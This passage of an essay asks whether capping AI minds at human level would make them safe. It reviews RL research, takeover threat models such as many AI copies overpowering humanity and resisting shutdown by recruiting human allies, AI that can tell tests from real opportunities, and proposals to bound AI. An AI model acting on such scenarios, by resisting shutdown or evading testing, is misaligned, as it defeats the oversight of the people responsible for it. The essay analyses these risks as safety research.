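*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The base models learned from problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. RL made them more consistent on problems of that length but didn't increase how many they could solve in 128 attempts. When the researchers applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base models could only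 occasionally solve, the models improved on those and on problems with 15 to 20. Even with 128 attempts allowed, the largest gain was 42 percentage points. RL on problems that were much too easy or too hard did not have this effect.

So Yue and colleagues may have found no new abilities because they tested mathematics and programming, which base models had already seen a lot of. A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already fits the task. It cites a theoretical result that standard RL can't make a model produce any answer to which the base model gives zero probability. This is a weak limit in practice, because language models give at least a tiny probability to almost every possible text.

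### Putting simple skills together

Much of the 2026 research is about whether RL can combine skills that a model already has. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the serial-reliability mechanism directly. They invented four systems of algebra, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube, and used RL to train models on single operations only. The models then improved on problems with two to five operations, which they had never practised. Their success rates on these problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

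Wang and colleagues give an example in which raising the accuracy of each step from 30% to 70% raises success on a five-step problem from 0.24% (0.3⁵) to 17% (0.7⁵). They treat this as a new ability because a model at 0.24% looks unable to solve the problem. But by their own formula, that model would have a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. With a reliable way to recognise the right answer, more attempts would be enough to solve the problem, even without better accuracy at each step.

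A model that performs each step reliably may still fail to combine them, though. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had mastered two kinds of algebra problem separately. Reinforcement learning extended their skill to chains of three to five problems if their earlier training had included examples that joined two, but otherwise produced no improvement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also warns that training skills one at a time may not prepare a model for tasks that combine them, whereas practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

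Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning (RL) depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it knows every part but never joins them correctly, it needs some examples of how to join them before RL can produce large gains. If it lacks the parts, it has to acquire them first. Qu tested this with three small models on artificial tasks and found that even models that performed each part reliably could fail to improve if no complete solution ever appeared during training.

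There is also evidence that longer chains can become possible without such help. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model could not practically reach complete solutions to the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model reliably found them within 16. Training the model only on its own successful answers improved it faster at first but then stopped helping.

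Results outside artificial tasks are less dramatic. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. The researchers call this a substantial expansion, but a five-to-one split can easily occur by chance, and they got the same split on simpler questions whose searches were independent. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger. A model trained to copy expert answers to the same practice questions solved only 73. It missed nine questions that the RL-trained model solved, and solved one that the RL-trained model missed.

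### Abilities that were already there

In many other cases RL mainly brings out existing abilities, and sometimes starting the model's answer with a particular word or two produces most of the same improvement. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for its RL-trained version. RL had also made the model much more likely to choose this opening by itself.

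The opening works because of how the model was trained. In one stage of its training data, 83% of the worked solutions began with "Okay". When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and repeated that stage, opening with "Chicken" gave 37% accuracy, up from 2%. The word contains no mathematics, but it leads the model to continue as if it were writing a careful solution.

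The first words of an answer matter less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) studied a model that RL had improved from 10% to 19% on 120 competition problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The researchers then let the base model write its own answers, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next word, or piece of a word, differed. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone.

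This is impressive evidence that the base model could already do most of the work. But the remaining 4% may not have been trivial, since a student given a hint at every difficult decision might also do well. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", so the model had to make the right choice at the right point.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short RL mainly taught a model to present its work properly. The model newly solved 29 problems, all of which the base model could solve within 64 attempts. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the researchers attribute partly to modest improvements in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL improved a model's answers without reshaping its internal signs of arithmetic errors. *LUMOS*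 (2026) suggests that RL builds real ability in smaller models but mostly makes larger ones more consistent, though this is an inference from RL's shrinking lead over another training method.

So RL can do both, depending on the task, the rewards and the base model. Almost all the evidence comes from small public models, most with under 15 billion weights. The leading companies use larger models and far more RL, so the failures in these experiments are a poor guide to what the largest systems can learn.

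### How much do the weights change?

Interest in RL comes partly from a finding that seemed to support the idea that tiny changes can make a network much more capable. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after RL and found that RL had changed only about 5–30% of their weights. When they repeated the training with only those weights allowed to change, they got an almost identical model. The changed weights were spread over nearly every layer, and the changes were too varied to amount to a few simple adjustments.

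But the number of changed weights depends heavily on how a change is defined. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences smaller than 0.00001, which can be a large proportional change for a very small weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured changes relative to each weight's size in *The Path Not Taken* and found that RL had changed between 8% and 64% of weights, depending on the model. It had changed 62% in the model that NVIDIA trained with ProRL.

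Many of the "unchanged" weights had also received adjustments. Models usually calculate with rounded numbers, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight can disappear. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights received a signal to change at each step, but about 99% stayed the same after rounding. They cite another group's finding that the effect disappears when training uses more precise numbers throughout. Zhu and colleagues add that rounding is only part of the explanation, because separate training runs on the same base model tend to change the same regions.

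RL therefore makes very small changes to a great many weights, selected because they improve the answers. A million tiny changes that all help can have a much larger effect than a million random ones, much as many slightly favourable settings can add up to an exceptional mind.

### From weights to the parameters of a mind

The weights in these results are more like the strengths of the connections between neurons, which change whenever a person learns something, than like parameters of a humanlike mind. Learning to read alters a vast number of connections but may leave a person's memory span and learning rate unchanged. RL is therefore more like practice than like being born with a different brain. A designer could keep every parameter at the human average and still get a mind that acquires unusual abilities through learning, as people do.

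Some of the same experiments include changes that resemble parameters. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and researchers can remove this randomness with a single setting. In tests by Zhang, Lu and their colleagues, removing it raised a smaller model's score from 10% to 17% on one competition exam and from 10% to 13% on another, where one problem is worth about three points. A larger model gained nothing on the first exam and less than three points on the second. A more elaborate method, which favoured whole answers to which the model assigned high probability, gained two to four points on easier problems, compared with 12 to 14 for RL, and showed no consistent gain on competition problems. Reducing noise in word choice could not replace learning, though the noise Millidge has in mind, which is inside a brain's calculations, might matter more.

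Learning rate is another setting with a close human counterpart, and networks can be very sensitive to it. The usual rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's RL experiments was 0.000003, and rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. An increase of about two thirds can therefore stop a network from learning. This modest change has a large effect, but it makes the network worse. The effect also depends on the training method, and nobody knows how much learning rates vary between people or how close the brain is to a similar limit.

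The puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest to showing a qualitatively new ability. The network's size and the puzzles stayed the same, and only the rewards changed. Worked examples might have taught the network just as well, in which case the ability was not beyond an ordinary learner. But the result gives some support to the reader who told Millidge that motivation matters as much as brainpower. People differ in how much satisfaction they get from partial progress, and some give up on problems that others enjoy for years. In a humanlike mind, that satisfaction would also be adjustable, and a designer who limited only memory, speed and size would not limit it.

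## What can many fast human-level minds do together?

Even if designers keep every mind's abilities within the human range, the safety argument still depends on its second step, the claim that a system made of such minds has power within the human range. That looks doubtful, because a company of 10,000 people can build an airliner, which no single engineer could do in a lifetime.

### Three forms of superintelligence

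In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three ways in which a mind or system could greatly outperform people. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to the book, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. It does best on tasks that its members can divide up and do at the same time.
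- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the things they can do.

A limit on each mind's ability restricts the quality of its thinking, but not its speed or the number of copies. A software copy of a competent engineer would stay within the limit even if it ran a thousand times faster than a person, and so would each of a million copies. While its supervisor slept for eight hours, the faster copy would have 8,000 hours to think, or about four years of full-time work. Designers could cap speed and hardware with separate rules.

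Running a mind faster and adding more minds help with different tasks. In the reading guide's example, someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. People in a group also have to divide up the work and tell each other what they have found. A single fast mind could therefore probably do anything a comparable group could, except where the group benefits from its members knowing different things. Copies of one mind start out knowing the same things, though they might make up for it by sharing memories directly.

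Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually create the other two. This is a serious problem for a limit on individual minds, because a million fast minds as skilled as good AI researchers might build one without the limit. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI already writes much of the company's code and may be one or two years from building its own successors without human help. Designers who rely on the limit would also have to control what the minds build.

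### How many copies could run?

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so the computers that trained it could run a great many copies afterwards. His estimate uses figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

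1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The same computers could therefore run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is enough for more than 300 million copies to work for a year. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about five billion. The copies would equal roughly 6% of that population, but this understates their labor, because a full-time employee works about 1,900 hours a year and a copy could work all 8,760. In a year, the copies could work as many hours as more than 1.4 billion full-time employees.

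The estimate is very sensitive to how much computation training takes. If developers could train a human-level system with a thousandth as many operations, and running it still took as much computation, the training computers would support only about 300,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow anyway, because they could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies with the same hardware. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, also finds a takeover plausible, but doubts that it depends on such enormous numbers of copies.

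Karnofsky thinks that a large population of AI copies would probably find a way to stop people from switching off their servers, for example by persuading human allies to rent servers for them. He compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. He also doubts that it would help much if many companies and governments had their own AI systems, since those systems might cooperate against people.

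This cooperation is the most doubtful part of the argument. Karnofsky deliberately sets aside whether AI systems would want to attack anyone and asks only whether they would win. If half the copies sided with people, the number of copies would be a poor guide to the outcome. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that today's fleets of AI systems don't all work together, but adds that companies can copy a fully trained "adult" AI immediately, whereas a new person takes decades to raise and train. So Karnofsky gives a good reason to reject the second step of the safety argument, but not to conclude that such a system would attack.

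Amodei describes a more powerful population, which he has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" since 2024. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Some of this population's power comes from the quality of each mind, because no human has been that good at biology, mathematics, engineering and writing at once. A limit on the combination of skills would exclude such a mind, while a rule that checked each skill separately against the best human might allow one only slightly weaker. But copying and speed would matter even if each mind were ordinary. A million copies of an average professional, running at 50 times human speed, could do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people in the same period.

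### Waiting for the rest of the world

Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software his geniuses use, may limit their speed. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers, which is now called Amdahl's law. If a share *w* of a project has to run at normal speed and the rest runs *s* times as fast, the whole project runs 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times as fast.

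Suppose a research project takes ten years, and one of those years is spent waiting for cells to grow and equipment to arrive. Minds that think a thousand times faster would do the other nine years of work in a little over three days, but the project would still take a year and three days. That is a 9.9-fold speedup, and even infinitely fast minds could not achieve more than a tenfold one.

| Share that has to run at normal speed | Speed-up with minds 10 times faster | Speed-up with minds 1,000 times faster | Greatest possible speed-up |
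|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

The law assumes the project stays the same, but fast minds might change it to avoid some of the waiting, by running a hundred experiments at once or thinking harder about which ones are worth running. They could not avoid all the waiting, since checking whether a vaccine still protects people after two years takes two years.

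The share of time spent waiting also varies greatly between tasks. Proving a theorem or looking for flaws in a program involves almost no waiting, while testing a drug involves a lot. This is bad for safety because an attacker can search for a flaw at machine speed, but a hospital that has to repair it may first need to schedule a shutdown and test its equipment.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will affect the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change, even if its capabilities improve quickly. Their argument is persuasive for AI that people choose to adopt, since companies have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and decide who is to blame for mistakes. It is less reassuring about a system that acts without permission, because such a system doesn't have to wait for companies to make those changes.

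More thinking may also achieve little if events are too hard to predict. Tiny errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and something similar may happen in politics. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. He cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead. Despite having no special expertise on most of the questions, superforecasters also outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Superforecasters are human, so a system could have thousands of minds that forecast as well as they do without exceeding the human range.

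### Would more minds make more discoveries?

The history of science gives some reason to expect disappointing returns from adding more minds. A commenter on the reading guide used four lists of important advances to estimate the number of advances per scientist. That number fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter attributes this to how science is organised, because a field can take in only so many papers, however many its members write.

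The lists may exaggerate the decline, since historians tend to pick a similar number of great advances from every period. But more careful measurements also show falling returns. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Another commenter, a physicist, thought that scientists had made the easy discoveries first. Early experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple and led to a Nobel prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment could require stacking several sheets without letting them touch in the wrong places.

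If attention is the bottleneck, AI copies that can read every paper and share what they learn might do much better than a human field of the same size. If instead the remaining problems are harder, the copies would find them as hard as people do, though they could put far more work into them.

### What teams of AI agents have done

A recent search for enzymes shows what many copies of a model can achieve on a suitable task. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that the company's model Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Even at human speed, that would be about ten years of full-time work for one person.

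The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One agent then noticed an odd pattern of repeated DNA beside an enzyme's gene. Similar repeats first led biologists to CRISPR, now a gene-editing tool. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that the agent spotted the repeats by eye. The other agents therefore helped mainly by searching more material, not by reasoning together.

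The search took less than a day, but the rest of the work is much slower. Working out what the search had found required experiments, which could go only as fast as the people and cells involved. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists do all the laboratory work. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes did.

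Credit for the discovery is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that his team had studied the same system for four years and had regularly used Claude in its research for the last three. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), he asked whether Claude had reached the result through its own reasoning or partly through his team's unpublished work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it does not train Claude on what users type, and that its biology team cannot see what they type. Nobody has shown that the team's work reached the agents. But if Mestre's team found the system first, the discovery was within human ability, and the agents' advantage was their speed and number.

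Other tasks benefit much less from a team. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with several kinds of team, giving them the same tools and similar budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

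Copies can also answer the same question and vote, which can make the group much more reliable than any one copy. If each copy is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 15 copies is right about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But copies of one model often make the same mistake. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer to a question and a 40% chance of giving the right one, a majority of 101 copies is right only about 2% of the time.

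A team can also behave differently from its members. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear, through an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. People in a group tend to leave a problem for somebody else, and humanlike minds might do the same. A mind that passes a safety test alone may behave worse in a group, so designers should test whole teams.

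### Is human-level power safe?

The third step of the safety argument is that societies can handle power within the human range. They usually can, but individuals and small groups have done a great deal of harm with human abilities. Amodei cites Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

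A few people can do even more if they have an advantage that others are not prepared for. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor, who ruled perhaps ten million people. The Spaniards had steel, horses and, later, many local allies. With these advantages, and with the empire already weakened by disease and a civil war, Pizarro did not need to be cleverer than the Incas.

Copying can give an ordinary mind a similar advantage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a 22-year-old graduate student, released a program that spread from one computer to another and disabled perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris said he hadn't meant to cause damage, but the program copied itself much faster than he had expected. That program could not think, whereas a copied human-level mind could look for new ways in whenever someone closed the old ones.

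Amodei suggests that societies are fairly safe from their most capable members partly because ability and the wish to kill rarely occur together. Someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A humanlike mind might have the same skills without a career or family to protect. If it followed orders, it could also use those skills for an angry person who lacked them. In either case, limiting it to human-level ability would not restore the usual link between skill and having something to lose.

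Copying one mind also removes the safety that comes from human variety. If one skilled person in 10,000 is dangerous, a workforce of a million includes about 100 dangerous people, and the other 999,900 can report them. Suppose instead that a developer trains one mind, which has a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and makes a million copies of it. Most likely none of the copies is dangerous, but if one is, the rest probably are too. Different instructions and experiences could make the copies diverge, but that can't be relied on to make them report one another.

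Tyrants have needed other people for nearly everything, and those people can refuse. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Amodei fears that AI could free autocrats from this dependence on human helpers. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". He argues that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best models, the values of about ten minds could decide almost everything.

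Time also limits human power. Stalin ruled for about three decades until he died, and his successors soon released many of his prisoners. A software mind doesn't have to age, and deleting one copy is a weak threat if others continue its work. It doesn't need sleep either, so its human opponents would have to work in shifts to get any rest.

Copied minds have weaknesses that people lack. They need computers and electricity, and their owners can pause them. Investigators can also put one copy through the same temptation a thousand times, resetting its memory after each attempt, and learn something about all the others. But the results would be misleading if the copy could tell a test from a real opportunity.

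## Can designers hold an AI system to human limits?

Two published plans describe how designers might keep an AI system within human limits, one by restricting its resources and the other by making it solve problems the way people do. Other researchers think likeness to humans is the wrong goal and would instead limit a system's computing power or what it can affect. A system could stay within most of these limits and still become much more capable than its designers intended.

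### Deliberate stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy call a system artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match human ability. Programmers already do this for other reasons. Enemies in shooting games often miss their first shot so that the player has time to notice the attack. The chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in one contest that it was human, partly because its developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges forgave its bad English.

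For safety, Trazzi and Yampolskiy want a general AI to be at most as capable as an average person. They suggest limits on several parameters:

| Parameter | Estimate for people | Suggested limit for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10¹⁵ bits (125,000 gigabytes) | About 10 megabits, and never more than 10 gigabytes |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to stored items |
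| Time to process a complex image | Up to a tenth of a second | An artificial delay |
| Time to make a choice | Longer when the options are more uncertain | The same relationship |
| Operations per second | At most 10¹⁷ | No more than a person |

Trazzi and Yampolskiy chose the 10-gigabyte storage limit because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes, and they considered it unsafe for a machine to have all of that permanently in memory. But 10 gigabytes is less than a ten-thousandth of their upper estimate for the brain, and a capable language model fits into it. The model with 4 billion weights that Sun and colleagues trained on programming puzzles takes up 8 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. A machine can therefore be far below the human range in storage and still know and do a lot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that a machine might store information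 much more compactly than a brain does.

Limiting computing speed has the same problem. Evolution didn't make the brain's methods as efficient as possible, so a machine that performs fewer operations per second than a brain could still think better. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge this and conclude that designers also have to restrict the software. They would forbid the system to rewrite its own code and perhaps encrypt the code as well. To the objection that the system might persuade a person to change the code, they reply that a machine of human intelligence wouldn't be persuasive enough. This assumes that the other limits have worked, and it underestimates how persuasive people can be, since ordinary con artists talk employees out of their passwords every day.

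The most unusual part of the plan is adding human biases. The planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long things will take, is supposed to spoil any plan to seize power. The spotlight effect makes people overestimate how many others are watching, so a machine that had it might behave just as well with little supervision. These biases are weak protection, since human plotters have them too and some coups succeed. Confirmation bias could even do harm. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope it would strengthen the machine's belief that it should help people, but it would strengthen the opposite belief just as much.

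They acknowledge other weaknesses in the plan. It applies only if the first general AI consists of networks that imitate parts of the brain. Its restrictions may be too tight to allow general intelligence, and a ban on self-modification may be hard to enforce. They also argue that fully describing human limits would be at least as hard as building a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The description would have to cover which questions a person can answer, how quickly, and with what mistakes.

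### Thinking the way people do

Conjecture would restrict how a system thinks. It wants its cognitive emulations to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A strong human player considers a few promising moves and compares the position with familiar ones, whereas a conventional chess program examines millions of positions a second. A system that plays like a human may win as often as the conventional program, but people can predict much more easily what it will find difficult.

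Conjecture wants to reproduce the steps of human reasoning rather than copy brains cell by cell, and any one step could run on ordinary code or on a neural network. It calls computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and it wants to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. By this standard a brain emulation is not much better than a language model, because its builders' only reason to trust it would be that they had copied a person they trust. As a test, Conjecture suggests that a safety scheme that relies on humans should still work after cognitive emulations replace them.

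According to Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company would avoid autonomous agents and swarms. It would assemble systems from small modules, each for a particular task, and keep a person in charge of the whole. This matters because limiting each mind does not limit what a million fast copies can do together. Conjecture says such a system would replace the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals with the risk of people misusing it.

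The original proposal gave few technical details because, Conjecture said, other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Several readers complained that it stated a goal but no way to reach it. One thought it resembled AI research before deep learning, when programmers wrote out reasoning by hand and got much worse results than networks later did by learning from data. That history is a good reason to doubt the proposal. Experts know much that they can't put into words, and if neural networks have to supply the missing intuition, the system will again depend on the opaque computation that the proposal calls Magic.

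Supporters replied that even an imperfect emulation would be easier to control than a person, because engineers could inspect and edit every connection. Another reader worried that nobody knows the upper limit of human thought. People became much better at arithmetic, with the same brains, once they had a number system with place values. An emulation that thought exactly as people do might find other such methods.

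Conjecture's own chief executive, Connor Leahy, conceded in a 2023 interview that he expected someone could make a cognitive emulation superhumanly intelligent just by changing variables, and that the safety argument would then fail. So humanlike reasoning doesn't limit a system's capabilities by itself. Someone would also have to restrict the variables and stop others from changing them.

In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now calls "cognitive software". Neither Conjecture nor anyone else seems to have demonstrated a general-purpose system whose designers could prove it was no more capable than a person.

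### Confining what a system can affect

A system can be safe without having a humanlike profile. *Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote in 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, would allow a system to be far better than people in one field if it lacked the abilities that would make it dangerous elsewhere. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an existing example. It does something no person can, but it can't cause a catastrophe by itself.

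Mateusz describes an AI laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It should not be good at understanding human psychology, which would help it manipulate people, or have the computer skills to copy itself onto other machines. A person or a simple automatic system would check every experiment before it went ahead. Operators would also need to be able to notice harmful effects and stop them in time, and they would need to be more certain that they could do so if the potential effects were larger.

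For narrow jobs this seems a better target than human likeness, because it restricts the things people worry about. It works less well where the useful ability and the dangerous one are almost the same. Mateusz's programming assistant should write secure software but be unable to plant a weakness, yet a programmer who knows how to prevent a weakness usually knows how to create one. Mateusz also excludes all AI safety research, because people don't understand the field well enough to say where the bounds should be.

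The plan depends on separating skills that tend to go together in people. Mateusz points to dyslexia and dyscalculia, which impair reading or arithmetic but leave general intelligence intact, and asks whether designers could produce similar gaps in a machine. In early 2025, models that OpenAI had trained heavily on mathematics and code were slightly worse than an older model at some language tasks, which suggested that designers could. Mateusz was unsure whether such gaps would last.

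### Computing power

An AI system's computation is easier to measure than its abilities, because anyone with access to the hardware can count arithmetic operations. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments limit the total computation that goes into any AI model to 10²⁷ operations and its running speed to 10²⁰ operations per second. Only a handful of companies can make the necessary chips, and they could build the limits into the hardware. For example, a chip could stop working after a set number of operations unless it received a new licence. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres away.

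These limits are much too high to keep a system within the human range. At 10¹⁴ operations per second for each human-level worker, the figure in Karnofsky's estimate, the speed limit would allow a million workers. At Trazzi and Yampolskiy's upper estimate for the brain, it would still allow a thousand. By that estimate, the brain of a 30-year-old has performed about 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of what Aguirre would allow for a model.

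Aguirre intends the limits to prevent runaway superintelligence. For less powerful systems he relies more on the law. Companies would be liable for any harm caused by a system that was highly intelligent, general and independent, even if they had not been negligent. They could avoid this liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre thinks such "Tool AI" could provide almost everything that people want from AI.

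Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed limit on computation. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that stayed within the limit for five years could perform as well as one that would have needed 98 times as much computation at the start (2.5⁵). In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated the improvement in AI models at about sixfold a year, which would raise the five-year factor to nearly 7,800.

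Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Aguirre set the limit at 10²⁷ because no system had used that many operations at the time. Those Claude models would have met the limit using less than a tenth of what it allows.

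A limit on computation would still slow progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help more as training gets larger. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. The yearly estimates come from a period when companies were increasing their computing power, so they probably overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a fixed limit.

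### Prediction error

A limit on what a model has learned would account for better algorithms, because it would apply however the model learned. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that gives every correct continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

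Perplexity can be hard to compare even between two companies' models, because they may split text into different pieces, called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in 16. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits it into two equally predictable tokens, its perplexity is only 4, although both models predicted the word equally well. Measuring perplexity per word or per letter would solve this.

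Another problem with perplexity, Kaplan points out, is that it measures a model before reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would not have accounted for the skill at programming puzzles that Sun and colleagues' model gained during that stage.

Perplexity also has no useful human level. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, so a limit at the human level would ban models that were already harmless and outdated in 2022. The companies' proposed limit would be far beyond the human level, and their models may reach that limit soon. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

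### Learning only from people

A designer might try to keep a system within the human range by training it only to imitate people. If a system learns chess from weak players, it seems it should play weakly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with a small language model and games from the website Lichess. The training data included only the moves and results, not the rules. They trained three versions of the model, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500.

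The first two versions reached a rating of about 1500, well above all their teachers. By the usual formula, a player rated 1000 should score about five points in 100 games against an opponent rated 1500.

The improvement came from removing randomness. Suppose that, in some position, 40% of weak players find the right move and the rest divide equally between four bad moves. A model that copies them faithfully chooses the right move 40% of the time and each bad one 15% of the time. Its users can adjust a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales them so that they add up to one:

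- At *T* = 1, the model chooses the right move 40% of the time.
- At *T* = 0.5, the probabilities are in the ratio 0.4² to 0.15², and the right move comes up 64% of the time.
- At *T* = 0.25, it comes up 93% of the time.
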